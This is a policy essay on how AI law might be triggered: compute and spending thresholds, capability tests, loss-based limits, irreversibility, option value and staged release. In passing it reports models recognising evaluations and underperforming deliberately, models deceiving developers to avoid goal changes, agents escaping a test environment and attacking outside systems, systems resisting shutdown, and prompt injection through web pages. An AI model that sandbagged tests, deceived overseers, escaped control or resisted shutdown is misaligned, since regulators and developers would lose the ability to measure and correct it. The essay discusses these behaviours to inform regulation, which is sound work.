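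Pretraining errors were still falling in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in late 2026, contrary to Caputo's suggestion in early 2025 that pretraining might be hitting a wall. But computation has become a worse guide to capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Models that had advanced the frontier were among those below 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used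 more.

If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California, but SB 53's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover most of its 2026 releases. The EU's lower compute threshold probably covers more of them, but it also covers more harmless models, and their number will grow as computation becomes cheaper. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, critics of SB 1047 had predicted both errors, saying that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine models while missing small ones that efficient training had made dangerous.

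Computation is also hard to count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, as an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that these later stages take 10 to 20 per cent of the total. At 20 per cent, the model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would have a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and would cross California's line. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a definition would still need to settle whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarted. It would also need to settle whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release, and whether a model trained with little computation counts if it is built on a better design that a regulated model produced. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the line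 would choose the most convenient answer.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply based on the size of a company's AI work rather than the properties of a model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expected frontier development to involve five to ten American firms.

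Proponents of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare AI with banking. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer resembles the bank because it keeps changing its models and runs them on its own systems. Several dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a method for training powerful systems, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal check. It might also have a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that can supply it, and the two could be dangerous together.

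A spending threshold is also easier to keep up to date, because companies change more slowly than models, and it exempts small developers. It applies before anyone has found a dangerous ability, which matters to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to identify the dangers.

Ball later worked at the White House, and Ziosi and colleagues list him as now at OpenAI, which such a law would regulate. His argument predates both jobs and does not favour large developers, since they would bear the duties.

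The main difficulty is that a small company could produce a dangerous model by copying a larger rival's work, modifying an open-weight model or finding a cheaper way to train. McCandlish's disclosure makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, although the cost of one training run is only part of what a frontier developer spends on research. California's revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, since its revenue could stay below $500 million indefinitely. A test based on research spending would catch it.

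Company size also can't determine what a company must do. A developer that spends $1 billion may build ten harmless models and one that can break into power stations, and the law needs a way to treat that one differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements could depend on a model's properties. Their proposal is therefore compatible with capability thresholds. Developers that spend enough would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, and those that find them would have to do more.

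### What mistakes cost

Any test will make mistakes, and whether it is worth using depends on how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose developers release 100 models and 5 of them are dangerous. A test catches 4 of the 5 but also flags 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Regulating a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a dangerous one unregulated does 50.

| Policy | Harmless models regulated | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
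|---|---|---|---|
| No mandatory rule | 0 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 250 |
| Rule for every model | 95 × 1 = 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Rule for models the test flags | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 60 |

The capability threshold does the least total harm here, even though 10 of the 14 models it flags are harmless, but this result depends on how harmful a miss is. If a miss does *m* times as much harm as regulating a harmless model, the total harm is 5*m* with no rule, 95 with a universal rule and 10 + *m* with the threshold. The threshold is therefore best when *m* is between 2.5 and 85, and having no rule is best when *m* is lower. For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, *m* could be in the thousands, and the universal rule would then do much less harm than the threshold.

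These calculations assume that the rule prevents all harm from a regulated model, and they leave out the cost of testing. The test's advantage over the universal rule is 35 units across 100 models, so it disappears if each test costs 0.35 units or more. This is a good reason to filter models first by company size or computation, which are cheap to check, and test only those above the threshold.

The result also depends on how accurate the test is. If it catches 3 dangerous models instead of 4, the total rises to 110 and the universal rule becomes the better choice. A safety margin can lower the total. If a lower threshold catches all 5 dangerous models but wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, the total falls to 40, which is better than under any of the other policies.

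California may move towards a universal rule for basic precautions. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would also gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. The cap would be a kind of capability threshold, since it concerns systems that can design their own successors. None of this is law yet. A universal rule costs less if its duties are light, so a legislature could impose light duties on every company and reserve expensive ones for the models that a test flags.

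### Whether tests find the danger

Tests tend to understate what a model can do. A tester has a few weeks, while users have months and can share what they learn. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, made this complaint about the model of that name, saying that the British government's AI Safety Institute had apparently received only shallow access before release, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A tester who meets a refusal may learn how good the filter is without learning what the model could do for someone who got past it. Thinking time matters too, since a reasoning model that fails in a minute may succeed in an hour.

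A law could reduce this problem by requiring that testers work with the filters off, the tools a skilled attacker would use and a generous computing budget. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which is more than most laws require. But better testing can't remove the problem when nobody has a good test, as OpenAI found with autonomy and Anthropic with biology. A legislature therefore has to decide whether an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold, and it should count if missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than wrongly flagging one.

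A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. To stay below a capability threshold it would otherwise cross, a model would also have to fail the test deliberately. Ball and Ramakrishnan note early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but they add that researchers dispute whether models would behave this way in ordinary use.

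Such errors might not be random, which is a danger to the principle. In the invented example, the test has the same one-in-five chance of missing any dangerous model. But if the models best able to hide an ability are also the most capable, the test will tend to miss the most dangerous ones. Testers can respond by training a copy of the model to do well on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to underperform deliberately. They can also look directly for signs of concealment.

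If finding a dangerous ability in a model brings expensive duties, its developer has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive "quite perverse" because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the dangers. A legislature can weaken the incentive by making tests compulsory for every company above a certain size, and by treating an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold, so that a company can't avoid the duties by skipping the tests.

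A company that sets its own threshold can move it or weaken the duties attached to it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Some revisions are sensible, because early thresholds rested on guesses about models that did not yet exist. Someone outside the company has to approve changes to prevent those that merely suit the company. An agency could approve a change faster than a legislature could amend a statute, though it would need staff who understood the tests.

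How dangerous a model is also depends on its tools and on how many copies work together. A model that can only write text is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser, a bank account and software for breaking into networks. Developers also divide tasks among many copies of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should count as safer than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets in 2026 acted as a swarm, and testing a single agent might not have predicted the attacks. Testers should therefore examine the whole system as the company will run it. That is possible for the developer's own products but much harder for an open-weight model, because nobody can list every tool that users will attach to it.

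The timing of tests is also a problem, because dangerous abilities arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and may exist long before release. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A threshold that applied only at release would not yet have covered that model. Amodei's proposed law avoids this by also requiring tests before internal use.

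A model can contribute to serious harm without having dangerous capabilities. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one assistant for shopping, office work and news. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page could turn it against its users, and a flaw in one widely used model could make many businesses fail at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that these attacks could do dramatic harm through a model that could never build a weapon. A capability threshold would miss these harms, so it can't be the only trigger in AI law. The number of users would be a better trigger for them, and the EU already considers it. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

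### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that lies between computation and capability. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

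Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

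Eight days later, OpenAI backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and said a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They mentioned perplexity as a way to measure progress.

Loss has a clear advantage over computation. If better software lets a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, a compute threshold may miss the model, but its loss will be just as low. Measuring loss also doesn't require testers to elicit specific abilities from the model. However, to compare their figures, companies would all have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

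Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets them out.

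Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal composite measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Companies could also manipulate the figure. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and would give up almost nothing to avoid the limit. A limit on pretraining would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed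 to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's proposed waiting period. Measuring overall ability and evasion brings back all the difficulties of testing, but a company can partly observe the effect on research in its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. California would need figures like these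 to enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement.

Both companies describe limits that developers would adopt for themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Outsiders could hold a developer to such a promise only if the developer named the loss it would not exceed and the milestone that would allow it to continue. A legislature could then write both figures into law, although Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests that a statute with only a loss figure would restrain the wrong model.

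## Irreversible harm

Under this principle, the law should control steps that nobody can reverse, and companies may learn by trial and error where they can correct their mistakes. If testing misses a dangerous ability, the damage is smaller when the developer can withdraw the model once the danger becomes clear. A developer can fix a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and the customer can file an amended return, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The principle can therefore call for regulating a model or leaving it to the company, depending on what the company does with it.

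### Three senses of irreversibility

Some events are physically impossible to undo. Death is the clearest example. A developer that posts a model's weights online also cannot delete them from other people's machines.

Other changes can be undone, but undoing them is far harder than preventing them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A school could ban chatbots quickly, but it would also have to rebuild the lessons, exams and habits that had developed around them.

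A self-entrenching change makes itself harder to reverse over time. An AI system that copied itself to other computers and earned money to rent more would be easier to stop on its first day than on its hundredth.

| Event | Why it is hard to take back | Sense | Last good moment for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Copies run without the developer | Physically impossible | Before publication |
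| Theft of weights | The thief keeps a copy | Physically impossible | Before the company has weights worth stealing |
| Loss of control | The system may spread or resist shutdown | Self-entrenching | Before the system gets tools and network access |
| Engineered pathogen | Deaths are final, and the infection spreads by itself | Physically impossible and self-entrenching | Before an attacker gets advice or materials |
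| Dependence on AI | People lose skills and firms dismantle older systems | Too costly, and later self-entrenching | While the older systems still work |

The law can forbid a company to release model weights, but a company doesn't choose to have them stolen, so a rule about theft has to require security in advance.

Loss of control is a matter of degree. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Developers can learn much from an escape if they can still shut the agents down. An escape becomes irreversible when the system can outlast every attempt to stop it, and by then it is too late to apply what developers learn. Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to study weak agents but becomes reckless when the agents are very strong.

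The principle is hard to apply to dependence on AI because there is no single step for a law to control. Each school or firm that adopts an AI system can still reverse its decision, at least for a while. But thousands of these decisions together may leave society as a whole unable to go back, and none of the people making them decides whether that happens.

### What waiting is worth

The economic argument for special care over irreversible decisions comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging without knowing how much people would value the forest in future. Preserving the forest has an extra value, which economists call option value, because the government can learn more and still log it later, whereas logging can't be undone.

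In an invented example with two periods, releasing a model earns society 10 in the first period. In the second, the model is either harmless (probability 0.8) and earns 20, or harmful (probability 0.2) and does 100 of damage. The government or company can find out which before the second period starts.

| Choice | First period | Second period, if harmless | Second period, if harmful | Expected value |
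|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good | 10 | 20 | −100 | 10 + 16 − 20 = 6 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 + 16 + 0 = 16 |
| Release, and withdraw if harmful | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 + 16 + 0 = 26 |

An irreversible release has a positive expected value, so a decision-maker who asked only whether the benefits exceeded the costs would go ahead, even though waiting is worth 10 more than releasing. A release that the company can withdraw is the best choice if the company discovers the danger and withdraws the model before it does any damage.

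This result depends on learning something in the first period. If no new information arrives, releasing the model in the second period has an expected value of 16 − 20, or −4. Nobody would release it then, so waiting is worth 0, and even an irreversible release is better. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to gather information, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as necessary for this kind of option value, so a pause during which nobody studies the model has none.

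Imperfect learning falls in between. Suppose a study would detect a harmful model with probability *k* and would never raise a false alarm. Waiting for the study and then releasing the model unless a danger is found has an expected value of 16 − 20(1 − *k*), or 20*k* − 4. This exceeds 6, the value of releasing at once, only if *k* is above one half, so in this example it would be worse to wait for a safety test that misses most dangerous models than to release at once.

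The size of the immediate benefit also matters. If the first-period gain is *g*, an irreversible release is worth *g* − 4 and waiting is still worth 16, so immediate release is better when *g* exceeds 20. A model that could end a pandemic this year might provide a gain that large, but a slightly better writing assistant would not.

Economists measure option value in two ways, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 16, the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it. The version more common in studies of investment is the net value of waiting. A legislature weighing a delay needs this second version, which subtracts the 6 that an immediate release would have brought and so comes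 to 10.

### From caution to law

A company that received all the gains and bore all the losses would make the same calculation and wait without being required to. The case for regulation therefore also depends on the premise that companies will take an irreversible step when society would do better to wait.

Externalities and competition can both have that effect. If the company in the example receives every gain but can pay for only 20 of the 100 in damage, release is worth 10 + 16 − 4, or 22, to the company, while waiting is worth 16. It will release the model whenever its share of the loss is below 50. Even a company that had to pay for all the damage would release the model if it expected rivals to take three quarters of its later gain while it waited, because release would be worth 6 to it and waiting only 4.

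Irreversibility is another reason to regulate even conscientious companies. If ten developers have similar models, a single release makes the result permanent for everyone. Suppose the models are dangerous, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most optimistic developer decides for the rest, the unilateralist's curse.

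Differences in optimism also make taxes a poor remedy. A regulator might charge each developer for the harm it expects, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that such a tax falls short when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. The paper proposes that the regulator decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or must first go through a limited trial. The regulator would then use the trial's results to release the system or withdraw it.

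The usual alternatives to advance rules are lawsuits, bad publicity and the rising penalties of responsive regulation. These can lead a company to behave better after a mistake, but a government can't rely on them if the first mistake is permanent and very large. Some irreversible losses, however, don't call for regulation. If a company corrupts its only copy of its training data, the loss may be irreversible, but the company bears nearly all of it and needs no law to make it keep a backup.

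### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

Regulators usually discuss irreversible risks in terms of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two of the best-known versions of it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it does not determine how much a government should spend. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and called for precautions against threats of harm to health or the environment in general. Their version gives irreversibility no special role.

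The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, replaced the general precautionary principle with two narrower ones. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give up some benefit now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, society gives up a first-period gain of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20. How much it is reasonable to give up depends on the details, so the principle justifies some delays but not others.

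His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst cases. A strict version uses the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is −90 for an irreversible release and 0 for waiting, so maximin favours waiting. It would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a million, because the rule does not weigh outcomes by their probability.

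Ignoring probabilities makes more sense when nobody knows them. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable if people could not estimate the probabilities, cared little about what they might gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution on climate change. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether they apply to AI. He accepts that nobody may be able to estimate the chance of horrific harm from AI over the next 50 years. But he denies that people care little about the gains, because a policy that eliminated AI's worst cases would also sacrifice enormous improvements in wealth, health and safety.

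Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by eliminating it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly, even without knowing the probabilities. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but a country that could easily afford the loss should not. The same test supports a duty to guard the weights of the most dangerous models, because it averts a very bad outcome and costs mainly money. A permanent ban on more capable models is much harder to justify under this test, because it gives up most of what those models could achieve.

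An obvious objection to giving irreversible harm special treatment is that almost everything is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) concedes this, noting that someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never use those hours for work. He replies that people who worry about irreversibility mean large changes for the worse that are very expensive or impossible to undo. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but too minor to need a government policy.

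A statute would therefore have to set thresholds for both how large the harm is and how hard it is to reverse. It might cover steps that could plausibly do more than $1 billion of damage and would cost at least 100 times as much to undo as to prevent. Such figures are somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but they would exclude nearly all the absurd cases the objection raises.

Sunstein also describes an ethical conception of irreversibility, in which some losses differ in kind from anything that might replace them. People who regret the extinction of a species don't think money could make up for it. Many people would say the same about a permanent loss of human control over AI, though in an option-value analysis they would have to represent it as just a very large negative number. The ethical conception explains why compensation would not be enough, but it doesn't settle how much society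 should give up to reduce the risk.

### Two models of AI adoption

Waiting can be worthwhile because of its option value, and economists have used related models to ask how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a slow start, whereas Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that adopting faster is often better. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

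In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once its extra output for the year exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the present value of everything lost by being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors should adopt as time passes.

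Their numerical example starts with *μ* at 20 per cent, *λ* at 5 per cent and *η* at 50 per cent. The product is 0.005, so a sector should adopt at the outset only if the year's gain exceeds 0.5 per cent of the loss from being stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent and the threshold to about 0.2 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

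Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

The 40-year figure depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a forecast. With *λ* at 5 per cent, if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so people learn little from each year without one. If it took two years on average, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years. The model also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below a discount rate of 4 per cent, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. The more robust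 result is that companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it.

A tax at a single rate would slow adoption but could not correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which the government lets low-damage sectors decide whether to adopt the technology and bars high-damage sectors from using it until a set date. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, doubts that sandboxes suit the general-purpose models underlying most AI products, because nobody can credibly estimate the consequences of misjudging a system with so many uses. A government could more easily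 restrict a hospital's use of such a model than decide which sector the model belongs to.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people learn by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

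In an invented example of learning by doing, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 4 of damage per period. Universal adoption has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, in the first period, but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, and the total is 0.5, compared with 0 for refusing to adopt. A perfect laboratory test would be better than either choice, since society would gain the 0.7 without the initial loss.

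Gans compares the best rate of first-period adoption with the best rate if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt less at first; mild pessimists adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less at first; pessimists do not change |

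Both kinds of learning occur with frontier AI. A laboratory can test whether a model explains how to grow a virus, but it can't easily discover how ten years of chatbots would affect education. Gans notes that laboratory tests reveal direct effects but miss how people later adapt. His argument is strongest for harms that appear gradually and that a government can respond to. It is weak for an engineered pandemic, because the first sign of the danger may be the pandemic itself.

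### Losses from delay

A rule that delays AI can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would have helped find a cure, patients who die during the delay can't benefit from its later release. Sunstein describes the same difficulty in environmental policy, where reducing fossil fuel use might increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. He concludes that regulators often face irreversible losses whichever option they choose.

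The only general answer is to compare the expected losses from delay with those from release. Suppose releasing a model now would bring forward by a year a treatment that saves 100,000 lives annually, while studying the model for another year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it reduced that chance by 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 100 million is 100,000. If the reduction were smaller, the delay would be a mistake, even though the catastrophe would kill a thousand times as many people as a year without the treatment.

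Caution is often the better choice because a one-year delay loses one year of benefits, while a large enough catastrophe also destroys the benefits of every later year. This argument is much weaker if the delay keeps being extended, and it doesn't help a patient with six months to live. A legislature could respond by exempting uses with large and immediate medical benefits, or by letting researchers use a model on the developer's own servers while its weights remain secret. The patient would then get the treatment without anyone irreversibly releasing the weights.

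### Rules that are hard to repeal

Regulation can also be hard to undo. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it as a barrier to new competitors, and agencies rarely push for their own closure. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI start from this problem in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They recommend that governments avoid overregulating now and build the capacity to regulate well later. They argue that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable may have no time to hire experts, collect information or obtain legal powers.

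Winter and Bullock's proposals include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, secure channels for sharing information with allies, definitions that officials can update without a new statute, and the capacity to test models before release. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to burden AI companies only negligibly. A negligible burden is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for compulsory testing, which they also mention, because testing could delay a release.

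This approach applies option value to the government's own choices, and it works well if the government can use its new capacity in time. It does not settle what the government should do if a company wants to take an irreversible step next month, before that capacity exists. A temporary rule limited to that step would keep more options open than doing nothing.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the rule, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. In the United States, the federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, but in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that it had set to expire.

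Sunset clauses are also a particular problem for rules meant to prevent irreversible harm. If a ban on releasing dangerous weights lapses for a week because the legislature is deadlocked, a company can publish them during that week, and restoring the ban will not bring them back. It would be safer to guarantee a vote on repeal at a fixed date and keep the ban in force until then. Letting reporting duties expire automatically does little damage, because a legislature can reinstate them later.

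### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policymakers should prioritize resilience, which means preparing society in advance to withstand and recover from harm. For example, they would rely on email filters and browsers to protect people against fraudulent emails written by AI, because a model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about what the user will do with it. They also warn that restrictions on the spread of powerful models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure could then hurt everyone.

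Resilience can change which choice is best. In the earlier example, an irreversible release was worth 6 because a harmful model did 100 of damage. If better defences cut the damage to 30, the release would be worth 10 + 16 − 6 = 20, compared with 16 for waiting. Immediate release would be the better choice whenever defences brought the damage below 50. Defences would also protect against models from foreign companies that ignore domestic law, and against people who steal models.

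Gans reaches the compatible result that the more a society invests in reducing the harm AI might do, the less it needs to know in advance whether the harm will occur. In his model of learning by doing with reversible adoption, mitigation therefore weakens the case for adopting AI quickly to learn about it.

Whether resilience is enough depends mainly on how much time defenders have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when inventors make rapid progress. Defenders would then have years to adapt. But a model can escape from its developer before any customer has adopted it, as the incidents of 2026 showed, and a stolen model can do harm with only one buyer. Developing vaccines and adding hospital capacity also takes longer than downloading a published model. Resilience works least well in the self-entrenching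 cases, because a system that resists shutdown may disable the defences meant to contain it.

Restriction can give people time to build defences. If software companies need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, a delay of that length reduces the damage. Extending it to six years would mostly postpone the benefits. Combining restriction with work on defences also gives the delay a natural end, when the repairs are complete.

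### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives companies some of the benefits of learning by doing without exposing everyone at once. A developer might first run a model inside the company, then admit a few vetted testers, sell access through its own servers, and only later consider publishing the weights. It can stop at any stage before the last. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers a form of this approach to a pause in development, proposing small-scale experiments that identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

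Suppose the model in the original example goes first to a tenth of its users, that even this limited release is irreversible, and that the trial detects 80 per cent of harmful models. Society gains 1 in the first period. A harmless model then goes to everyone, which adds 16 to the expected value. A harmful model does 10 of damage if the trial catches it, which reduces the expected value by 0.2 × 0.8 × 10, or 1.6, and the full 100 if the trial misses it, which reduces the expected value by another 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, or 4. The total is 11.4, compared with 6 for releasing the model to everyone at once. Waiting for a perfect laboratory test would be better still, at 16, but a staged release is better than waiting for a test that detects fewer than about 77 per cent of harmful models.

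OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes between February and November. It released the largest after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Each release was irreversible, but the early ones were of less capable models. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so its safe release is poor evidence that staging would catch a dangerous model.

Small trials are also better at finding accidents than deliberate misuse. Vetted testers will notice if an agent deletes their files, but they are unlikely to include a terrorist. Moving from a thousand users to a million can reveal misuse that the smaller trial could not, and the developer can still suspend accounts or add filters, which it can't do after it publishes the weights. A law based on irreversibility could therefore leave the early stages largely to the company, as long as the model could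 not escape or be stolen during them, and require outside approval before the company publishes the weights.

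## How much evidence should come before binding rules

One widely held principle is that the law should make companies disclose what they know while a risk is still unproven, and impose binding limits once evidence shows that the risk is real. Its supporters argue that a rule written before anyone understands a danger will probably restrict the wrong things, whereas disclosure costs little and supplies the facts for a better rule. They also have to assume that there will still be time to act once the evidence is available, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

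### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments that wait for evidence may act too late. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A commission sixty years later could have listed crashes, smog and congestion, but by then planners had laid out whole towns for drivers.

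Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct, which resembles the economists' argument about option value. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. A disclosure law fits his advice, since a legislature can repeal a reporting duty without much disruption.

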